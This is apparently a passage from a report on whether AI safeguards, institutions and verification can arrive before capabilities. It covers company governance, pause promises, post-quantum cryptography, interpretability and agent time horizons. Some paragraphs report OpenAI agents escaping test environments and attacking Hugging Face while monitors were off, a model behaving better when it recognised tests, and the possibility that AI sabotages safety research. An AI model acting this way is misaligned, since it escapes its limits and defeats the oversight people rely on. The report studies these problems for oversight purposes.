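Neural networks probably didn't win by luck, though chips built for video games helped them succeed sooner. The transformer's exact form owes more to chance, but the field was always likely to settle on some design that trains quickly on parallel chips. Models trained on human text had such a large advantage in learning that they would probably have come before capable general agents in most versions of history.

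Readable reasoning is harder to classify. Models write out intermediate steps because doing so improved their results, which is an effect of competition, and they use ordinary language because they first learned from human text. They needed to write so much because of a limit of the transformer that nobody chose for safety. Companies now have commercial reasons to loosen that limit, so competition may well remove the readable reasoning it helped to produce.

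So far, readable reasoning is easier to abandon than QWERTY or railway gauge, which lasted because switching was expensive. Developers can change the design with each new generation of models, and not much holds them to readable reasoning. This could change if auditors, insurers and accident investigators came to depend on reading it. A company that switched to neuralese, which people can't read, would then lose customers or insurance cover, and might decide that the savings weren't worth it. But those institutions would have to be in place before neuralese became much cheaper than written reasoning.

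## What rules and institutions have done to the order

Since 2015, AI companies and governments have set up several institutions to keep safety from falling behind capabilities. Founding the right one early can influence which capabilities and safeguards arrive first if the institution lasts, but it achieves little if companies rewrite the rules as soon as they become expensive to follow.

### OpenAI's nonprofit

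OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control, with a cap on what investors could earn. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board had the legal right to remove him, but couldn't keep him out without losing most of the staff.

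OpenAI later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025), the company changed its plan after the attorneys general of Delaware and California intervened. Under the final arrangement, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose.

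Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) counted 20 concessions to the two officials. The most important apply to safety and security decisions, in which directors must put the mission ahead of shareholders and the Foundation can halt a model's release. Bracy (2026) explains in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special class of share also lets the Foundation keep control of the company's board even if it sells its 26% stake. But investors' profits are no longer capped.

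The Foundation has used some of these powers. Its safety committee is responsible for overseeing the company's safety and security practices. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that nobody had resisted. Not For Private Gain (2026) calls this encouraging, but found no public sign that the committee, whose members are all part-time, has its own staff. It is also unclear whether anyone told the committee that OpenAI's agents had been escaping their test environments before they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

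According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a review by critics of the restructuring, nine of the 11 directors of the Foundation, which oversees the company, also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano. Christiano, who defended his early RLHF research, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second independent director.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' vote

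Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023. The company described the trustees as "financially disinterested" and said they would gradually gain the power to choose a majority of its directors. In an October 2026 article on Anthropic's filing to go public, Fortune reported that the trust elects a majority of the board and that trustees may not directly hold the company's stock.

The filing also disclosed that the seven co-founders hold a single share through a jointly owned company. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, enough to outvote all public shareholders combined. The founders' control ends after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the holding company.

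Anthropic has therefore kept the trust, but in 2023 it said that a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that rule still applies and the founders' shares count towards the supermajority, the other shareholders cannot reach it without them, and the trust will probably last as long as the founders support it. This arrangement gives strong protection against impatient investors but very little against a mistake by the founders.

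### Promises to pause

The companies' voluntary safety frameworks have changed more. In September 2023 Anthropic said its new Responsible Scaling Policy would require it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it couldn't meet the safety standards for them. In Version 3, from February 2026, Anthropic replaced that general promise with a narrower commitment to delay when it had a significant lead. It listed stronger measures as recommendations for the whole industry, partly on the argument that rivals won't wait. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by July 2026. On its web page about the policy (2026), it calls the policy "a voluntary framework".

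Anthropic still sometimes delays its models. On 30 November 2026 it postponed its latest one by six weeks to improve safeguards against hacking, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it might wait longer, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). The company's behaviour can evidently change in a different way from its written promises.

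OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a better test, because one of OpenAI's models has reached the level at which the company had promised to stop development. Under the first version, from December 2023, only models rated "high" or lower after safeguards "can be developed further", which ruled out further development of any model still rated "critical", the top level. Not For Private Gain notes that the current version, from April 2025, also calls for stopping development at that level.

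In August 2026 OpenAI preliminarily found that its Astra model might have critical hacking capabilities. It paused some training and testing, promised new safeguards, and restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that a few days later OpenAI said it would soon release Astra broadly but at first limit its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers.

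The promise seems to have slowed some work for a few weeks. However, OpenAI was supposed to decide what safeguards a critical model would need before it had such a model, and Not For Private Gain says it was improvising them afterwards. OpenAI had also promised to review the framework at least once a year, but after 17 months the text still didn't reflect the company's new structure.

Laws can make such promises binding, but the threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less. California's SB 53 lets the state penalise a large AI developer that breaks its own published framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. According to Not For Private Gain, this framework leaves out the commitment to stop at the critical level and says only that OpenAI "may solicit and obtain input" from outside testers.

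Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that frameworks can also weaken without anyone editing them. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, engineers had recorded seal damage on earlier flights. Each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was dangerous. Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could drift the same way, because the people who write the safety rules also decide whether the company has met them.

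Barkett and colleagues draw their evidence from three disasters, chosen because investigators had documented them well. They accept that these cases show how organisations can drift into danger, but not how often they do. The outside body they recommend, with its own funding and the right to publish its findings, would make the drift easier to spot.

### Government institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security, and has continued to fund it. In June 2025 the US government turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, whose tasks include guarding American companies against burdensome foreign rules.

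Neither body began with the power to block a model. In late 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent tests.

| Early choice | What happened by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit control | The Foundation keeps its legal powers, but shares most of its directors with the company and has lost the profit cap | Weakened |
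| Anthropic's trust | It elects a majority of the board, alongside a founders' vote on most other matters | Kept |
| Promises to pause | Anthropic narrowed its promise, and OpenAI continued after a partial pause | Weakened |
| Safety institutes | Britain renamed its institute and the US gave its own a different purpose | Kept in Britain, replaced in the US |

Who could change these arrangements seems to have mattered more than when they began. OpenAI couldn't easily drop nonprofit control because two state officials could object, whereas either company could rewrite its safety framework without asking anyone. Companies can also drop the norm of keeping models' reasoning readable without anyone's permission. Four cases are limited evidence, and none is older than 11 years, so we can't tell from them whether any AI institution will last for decades.

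### Cryptography with a replacement ready

Cryptography gives clearer evidence that people can prepare protection before a danger arrives. Most secure connections on the internet rely on public-key cryptography, which depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but extremely hard to solve. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve the problems behind the most common systems. In 2016, although nobody had such a computer, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, invited designs for replacements.

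Cryptographers then spent years trying to break the candidates. In 2022, researchers broke two well-known ones, one of them in about an hour on an ordinary processor. NIST published the first three finished standards in August 2024.

The warning in December 2026 came from AI rather than a quantum computer. Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that each company, while testing models it hadn't released, had independently discovered weaknesses in certain cryptographic methods that secure internet traffic. These weaknesses come from the mathematics itself, so they were there all along. They don't affect NIST's new standards. The NSA, the US intelligence agency that protects classified systems, and two other government bodies saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

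Having replacements ready saved years. NIST took nearly eight years to get from its call for designs to finished standards. If it had started in December 2026, at that pace it would have finished in 2034. Instead, organisations could start installing the replacements at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI brought their own switch forward from "several years out" to the first half of 2027.

The replacement also let officials tell people what to do without revealing the weaknesses to attackers. Without it, a public warning would have encouraged attackers to look for those weaknesses when most defenders had nothing to install.

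This secrecy has a drawback. Soghoian (2026) argues in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that people panic when they lack solid information, and that carrying out a major upgrade in a panic is expensive. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and had been briefed on the discoveries, advised people to assume a problem with anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography (comments collected in Tsai, 2026, *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*). That advice covers so many systems that it doesn't help a hospital decide which one to fix first.

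Cryptographers had correctly predicted which part of the system might fail, but they had prepared for quantum computers, and AI found the weaknesses first. The preparation still worked, with some luck, because the new standards rely on different mathematics.

The replacements might have problems too. In late November 2026 Anthropic published results on the type of mathematics behind two of the three standards. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the company was "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. Otto linked the NSA's warning to these results, but Anthropic and OpenAI later said that the undisclosed weaknesses were unrelated. NIST (2026) examined Anthropic's results and remains confident in its standards.

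The third standard, for digital signatures, uses different mathematics, so it could serve as a fallback for one of the other two. Security specialists also recommend "crypto-agility", which means knowing where an organisation uses cryptography and being able to replace it without disrupting other work. This matches Collingridge's advice to prefer decisions that are easy to correct.

### What slow migration left exposed

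A finished standard protects only those who adopt it. In 2022 the US government set a goal to stop using vulnerable cryptography by 2035, according to Stern (2026). *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks*, a White House executive order from June 2026, set earlier deadlines for the most important civilian systems. They must use the new methods for agreeing secret keys by the end of 2030 and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Even these deadlines fall six or seven years after NIST finished the standards.

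The delay matters even if nobody can break the old cryptography yet. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, the NSA warned. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. An organisation is in trouble if

x + y > z

where x is how many years its information must stay secret, y is how many years it will take to switch, and z is how many years remain until someone can break the old system.

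Suppose a clinic's records must stay secret for 10 years, the switch takes 4 years, and an attack becomes possible in 12. Since 10 + 4 is more than 12, records the clinic sends in the last 2 years of the switch will be readable while they are still sensitive. Finishing in 2 years would prevent this. But if an attack becomes possible in 5 years, even switching today is too late for records that someone copied during the past 5 years.

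A delay in switching signatures usually does less harm than a delay in switching encryption, which probably explains the later deadline. A forged signature is dangerous only while someone still trusts the old method. A clinic can stop accepting old signatures, but it can't take back a copy of an encrypted file. Equipment that nobody can update is an exception, and the NSA advises organisations to identify it.

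As with HTTPS, progress has depended on who has to act. Cloudflare reported in October 2025 that more than half of the human web traffic it handled used quantum-resistant methods to agree on encryption keys. A few browser makers and large network companies could make that change for nearly everyone, but hospitals, power companies and small firms have to find and replace old cryptography in their own equipment, often with little money or staff.

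Governments can force some of this work. New purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant cryptography from 1 January 2027. The Department of War's *DoW PQC Strategy* requires all the department's systems to support the new methods by the end of 2030 or be phased out. The June order also directs officials to propose a rule for federal contractors, which would cover many private companies. Businesses that sell nothing to the government could still delay the change.

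### HAWK, broken before anyone relied on it

HAWK was a candidate for another US standard for quantum-resistant digital signatures and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with researchers, had found an attack that significantly weakened HAWK. The model worked for about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day.

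The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each additional bit doubles the work an attacker has to do, so going from 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

No production system used HAWK, so nobody had to replace anything. If the same weakness had been discovered ten years after a government adopted HAWK, engineers might have had to find and update millions of devices that used it.

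Outsiders could also check the result without trusting Anthropic. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that a complete attack of this kind is extremely easy to verify, because anyone can run the code on a weakened version and see whether it recovers the keys. He finds subtler results harder to check. Experts often have to confirm that even a machine-checked proof proves the right statement.

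Green also thought AI had become good at this work at an ideal time, because the world is halfway through changing its cryptography and people can still reject a weak design before they depend on it (quoted in Willison, 2026). He made an exception for the case where AI solves all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on, since there would then be nothing to switch to.

The same capability can therefore help attackers or defenders, depending on whether people find a weakness before or after they adopt a system. For this reason, Soghoian thinks telling AI companies to stop such research would be unwise, and he doubts it would work. He cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already shut some of it down. Restrictions on publishing attack methods may give defenders more time, but a ban on looking for weaknesses would also stop defenders from finding them.

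### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off some experiments with recombinant DNA. The request covered only the two kinds that worried them, which were putting genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria that didn't already have them, and combining bacterial DNA with DNA from animal viruses.

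About 150 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to continue recombinant DNA research. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment and to keep a few experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned this approach into detailed guidelines in 1976.

Some of the precautions didn't exist yet. The scientists wanted bacteria that couldn't survive outside a laboratory, so that an accidental release would do little harm. A team led by Roy Curtiss at the University of Alabama spent more than a year developing such a strain, and the NIH approved it in 1976. Researchers couldn't do some of the riskier experiments until they had a strain like this.

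Several things made the pause workable besides the small, publicly funded network of scientists that Parson describes. It lasted only about seven months, covered experiments that people could easily identify, and came with a date for discussing how to resume. Hardly any money was at stake, since Genentech, the first big company built on the technique, was not founded until 1976.

In 1974, biologists paused some recombinant DNA experiments because they feared accidents. The accidents never happened, and the NIH began relaxing its rules within a few years. The pause shows that researchers can put a precaution before a capability, but not that the precaution prevented a disaster. The biologists also had less to lose than AI companies would in a comparable pause now. A biologist might have lost a year's lead over a rival laboratory, whereas an AI company could lose billions of dollars.

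### Conditions for more autonomous AI

Burnham wants governments to agree on conditions for AI before it can improve itself without human direction. On 30 November 2026 he called for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
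- Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine, and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

The condition about control is the most important and the furthest from being met. In a letter to Burnham the day before, the AI Security Institute's leaders wrote that there are "no known methods" for making sure a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and they saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). Nobody can yet tell an AI company to install a particular method of control, the way cryptographers could tell people to install a particular standard.

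Britain also can't require other countries to join. Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that he wanted one set of global principles for advanced AI. Hours earlier, President Trump had told the same meeting that he would resist attempts to restrain it, as Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reported. The compact is still a proposal, and the institute hasn't yet published the standards that would give it detail.

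Companies have also made proposals. Anthropic has urged the US government to arrange pauses in training. It also plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. OpenAI would find it harder to drop a legal requirement for audits than its own framework.

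A pause also needs a condition for ending it. The biologists of 1974 could resume an experiment once they had suitable laboratories and bacteria. If governments stopped AI training until models were "safe", companies and inspectors would argue about whether they were, and the more forceful side might win. A test both sides had accepted in advance would make the decision easier to defend.

### When people can choose the order

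In each successful case, people had identified a threat in advance and had a replacement or precaution they could test, and some organisation could make others use it.

| Case | Threat | Replacement or precaution | Who could require it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Plausible but unconfirmed | Secure laboratories and weakened bacteria | NIH, for research it funded |
| Quantum-resistant cryptography | Foreseen since 1994 | Public standards since 2024 | The US government, for its own systems and suppliers |
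| HAWK | Possible flaws in any new design | Other designs | NIST, by refusing to adopt HAWK |
| Manchester Compact | Loss of control over AI | No reliable method yet | Nobody, unless countries agree |

Institutions can act before a threat is certain, as recombinant DNA shows, and without predicting its exact cause, as cryptography shows. It is more of a problem when nobody can test the replacement, because people may switch to something just as dangerous. Governments also have limited power to require a switch. The US government, for example, can't directly protect a foreign hospital that keeps using old cryptography.

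In both cryptography and biology, the organisation that could require the precaution existed long before anyone needed it. NIST had published cryptographic standards since the 1970s, and the NIH already paid for the relevant research. This is a reason to give AI inspectors legal powers before they have very good tools. They could start with incident reports and access to models, and add tests as researchers develop them.

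Some narrower rules could meet all three conditions now. OpenAI has acknowledged that its systems for monitoring models' reasoning weren't running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. A government could require companies to run a monitor whenever they test an agent's hacking skills. Inspectors could plant known examples of misbehaviour in the records and count how many the monitor caught. If it caught only 60 out of 100, they could require a better monitor before the company tested a more capable agent. The rule wouldn't protect anyone from misbehaviour that neither the inspectors nor the monitor could recognise, but at least one safeguard would be in place before the capability it is meant to monitor.

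## In what order autonomy, interpretability and verification are arriving

A government can require a safeguard before a capability only if the safeguard works and the capability hasn't already arrived. As of December 2026, AI is most autonomous in work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and much of programming. Machine-checked proof has advanced just as quickly, but people still can't prove much about what a large model will do, and interpretability gives only partial answers.

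### How long agents can work alone

METR's best-known measure of autonomy is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task it has an even chance of completing. METR's researchers measure length by timing people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, though the model may finish them in minutes.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the length would reach ten working weeks by late 2027.

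The growth rate is more certain than the horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran an earlier version of the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that margin applies to Astra, a 40-hour horizon could be anything from 17 to 92 hours.

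Proportionally equal increases in task length aren't equally hard for AI, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

AI does worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But models are improving. METR rates newer ones, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year ago were "clearly below" it.

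These results are for public models, and companies have stronger ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three unreleased Anthropic models from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored well higher on general capability than Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

### What happens on real work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, reports that the company's agents doubled their success rate on research tasks that take humans two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks that involved the code that runs trained models.

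The value of a 46% success rate depends on how easily someone can tell which tasks succeeded. If researchers hand over 100 three-hour tasks, the 46 successes save them 138 hours of work. Checking each result for half an hour takes 50 hours, so they gain 88. If each check takes an hour and a half, checking takes 150 hours, and doing all the tasks themselves would have been faster.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks METR's horizons give a badly misleading picture of such work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google, using a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. He estimates that METR's method would have given the best models of 1 September a horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's real research tasks (about 12 minutes) and 177 times the figure for Google (about 9 minutes).

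Part of that gap comes from comparing the best models anywhere with the ones each company was using. When Naam matched the models, the ratios fell to 33 and 41. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible, even for a person. But a 33-fold gap is still too large to ignore, and it fits METR's finding that AI does best where a computer can check the answer.

An unreliable agent can still be dangerous. If an agent has a 10% chance of escaping its test environment each time it tries, and it tries 20 times, it has an 88% chance of escaping at least once. So people may need to inspect agents well before the agents are good at their jobs.

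Agents already do so much work that it is difficult to inspect. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September with the same main title, found that by mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Someone who spent two hours a day reviewing their share of that work would have less than five minutes for each hour of agent work.

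People still provided most of the direction. Researchers used agents very little for high-level planning, and they had to intervene in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded. OpenAI nevertheless said it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. It wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### What interpretability can find

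In April 2025 Amodei wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability was in a race with model intelligence. He thought interpretability was on course to diagnose even very advanced AI dependably within five to ten years, but that AI as capable as a "country of geniuses" might arrive as early as 2026 or 2027. He therefore set Anthropic the goal of getting interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

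Researchers first have to find parts of a network that mean something. For years most of them believed that each neuron, the simple unit a network is made of, mixed several unrelated concepts, so they trained a second network to separate the mixture into "features", such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge. In 2024 Anthropic found over 30 million features in one of its models. Amodei estimated that even a small model might have a billion, so most features remained unlabelled.

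Some researchers now think the neurons are easier to read than they seemed. Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative signals separately. In November, Anthropic reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. If this holds for the largest models, researchers could read a network directly instead of relying on a second network that introduces its own errors.

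Knowing what each part of a model does isn't enough to know what the whole model will do, just as a list of a company's employees and their job titles wouldn't reveal whether the company was planning a fraud. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's most ambitious attempt to follow a model's reasoning from part to part, gave satisfying explanations for about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

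Even so, researchers have used interpretability to find things that mattered. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, using interpretability among other methods. The fourth, which could chat with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, failed.

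Later that year, before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found signals inside the model linked to recognising a test. When researchers suppressed those signals, the model sometimes behaved worse. Some of its good behaviour in tests had apparently depended on recognising them as tests, which would have been hard to establish from its answers alone.

It is hard to conclude anything when a search for deception in a model finds nothing. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that current methods leave too much of a model unexplained to rule out deception. He favours using these methods as one safeguard among several.

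Suppose that one model in ten has a serious hidden problem, and an inspection catches 90% of such problems with no false alarms. A model that passes then has about a 1% chance of having the problem. If the inspection catches only half of them, the chance is about 5%. Researchers can estimate the catch rate by planting problems, as Marks and colleagues did, but problems that arise by themselves may be harder to find. Amodei's goal depends on the catch rate for those problems, which is unknown and which the neuron results don't measure.

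Meanwhile, models are doing more reasoning that only interpretability could reveal. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon without a written chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had expected models to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

### Machine-checked proof

Verification has kept up with autonomy best in mathematics. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began a project, with five years of funding, to turn much of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. In September 2026 Anthropic published a complete version, which dozens of AI agents had written in 11 days under one researcher, according to the company's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

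A month later, Axiom Math announced a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Its staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days. The work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor, according to the company's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

Nobody has to trust the agents that wrote these proofs, or understand how they work, because the checking program verifies each proof. Immediate checking also explains some of the speed, since developers can train models on millions of attempts without a person marking any of them.

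The same method can protect people from mistakes in software. A company could ask an agent to write a payroll program together with a proof that it never pays the same invoice twice. But the proof would cover only the program, so it wouldn't stop the agent from emailing staff records to a stranger while writing it.

### Proving what a trained network will do

To rule that out, someone would have to prove something about the agent itself. Researchers have done this for very small networks. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford proved several properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 hidden units. Large language models are much larger, with billions of parameters.

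The most obvious way to prove how a network behaves is to try every possible input. If a network picks the largest of four numbers, each between 1 and 64, there are about 17 million cases, and a computer can run them all. A language model with a 100,000-word vocabulary has 10^50 possible ten-word prompts, which is too many for any computer to run.

A shorter proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues showed this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), for tiny transformers that find the largest number in a list. The better the researchers understood a network, the shorter they could make a proof that still gave a useful lower bound on its accuracy. Proofs about large networks may therefore not arrive until interpretability is much better, however good AI becomes at writing proofs.

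Deciding what to prove is also a problem. "Never deceives its user" has no exact definition, unlike "the largest number", and a proof of something slightly different could give people unwarranted confidence.

### Checking that a rival keeps an agreement

An agreement between companies or countries does not need a proof, as long as each side is confident it would notice if the other broke a limit. Most proposals have relied on counting computation, because training a leading model has required thousands of specialised chips that use a lot of electricity and are hard to hide. California's SB 53, for example, counts a model as "frontier" if its training takes more than 10^26 operations.

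Many of the models that threshold was meant to catch now fall below it. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time, 机器之心 reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, attributes this to better algorithms, which he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in capabilities.

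*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that better algorithms reduce the computation needed to train an equally capable model about sixfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^26 operations today, and that each chip does 10^15 useful operations a second. Training it would take 10,000 chips about 116 days. After three years of sixfold gains, it would take 216 times less computation, so about 46 chips could do it in the same time. Inspectors would find 46 chips much harder to locate than 10,000.

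The example somewhat exaggerates the problem, because a cheat would need the newest algorithms and some gains appear only in very large models. The most capable models will also continue to need the most computation, which Kaplan still calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Inspectors could therefore limit a company's total computation, or lower the threshold every year. But they can't expect a fixed threshold for a single training run to correspond to the same capabilities in 2030.

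Limiting one model also frees chips for others. In the week after OpenAI restricted work on Astra in August 2026, computing power for Astra-class models fell by another 59% in the kinds of training that the company's September report analysed. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models.

Pachocki has proposed limits based on pretraining loss. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Adequate understanding and monitoring would then have to arrive before further gains in pretraining, even if better algorithms let a company reach the same loss with less computation. But pretraining loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that comes later, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its agents much more capable. Outsiders would also need a way to verify the loss a company reports.

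Inspectors inside a company could do that, and METR has tried something similar. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in 2026, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR estimated from this work that the rate of progress there had roughly doubled, though 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate wouldn't have surprised the evaluators. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the evaluators could publish their main conclusions but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative.

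Anthropic's stated wish to avoid helping other developers is reasonable, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Access also doesn't settle every question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

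Anthropic now plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes three public measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and where the computing power goes. Such arrangements could work between companies that agree to them, but the United States and China would each have to let in inspectors who might learn its best methods, and nobody has shown how to prevent that.

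### Which research AI speeds up first

AI may soon do much of the work on interpretability and verification, so the present order could change quickly. But the AI safety researcher Jan Wehner forecasts that most capabilities research will speed up tenfold before safety research does. He rated five areas of each from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combining his own judgement with ratings by three AI models. A higher score means that AI is expected to speed up the research sooner. Capabilities research averaged 6.45 and safety research 5.21.

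His main reason, like Cotton-Barratt's, is that success in capabilities research is easier to measure. A researcher with a new theory of alignment may not know for years whether it is right. Companies also have more to gain from capabilities, and a misaligned AI might quietly sabotage safety research in particular. The one large advantage of safety research in his model is that it needs less computing power.

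Wehner spent about a week on the forecast and asks people to take it lightly. The gap depends heavily on two factors, feedback and computing power. If safety research had feedback as good as capabilities research has, its average would rise to 6.39 and the gap would almost disappear. Doubling the weight on computing power, without changing any ratings, would narrow the gap to 6.00 against 5.85. He also accepts that a general advance in AI might speed everything up at nearly the same time.

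The evidence from 2026 supports his general claim better than some of his individual ratings.

| Research area | Wehner's rating | Related evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and inference efficiency | 7.09 | OpenAI's agents failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 5.93 | METR's staff found none of the tests that AI designed useful |
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments |

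He gave efficiency his second-highest rating overall and tests for dangerous capabilities his highest rating in safety, so AI has struggled in two areas where he expected it to help early. AI could still speed up work in both areas, because agents that complete a quarter of the work unaided can save researchers a lot of time.

The counter-argument is that much safety research is more like engineering than philosophy. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* argues that how much AI speeds up research depends mostly on how conceptual the work is. The researcher who wrote it considers their own work unusually conceptual, and so expects larger gains for safety research on average. The post doesn't recommend racing ahead to get those gains, because "the more momentum something has, the longer it takes to stop it".

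Protective research with checkable results has already sped up a great deal. The attack on HAWK is one example, and the advances in machine-checked proof are another, since they improve a verification tool. This suggests that Wehner's distinction between safety and capabilities research matters less than whether a computer can check the work. But a computer can check a larger share of capabilities research than of safety research, so his forecast is probably still right on average.

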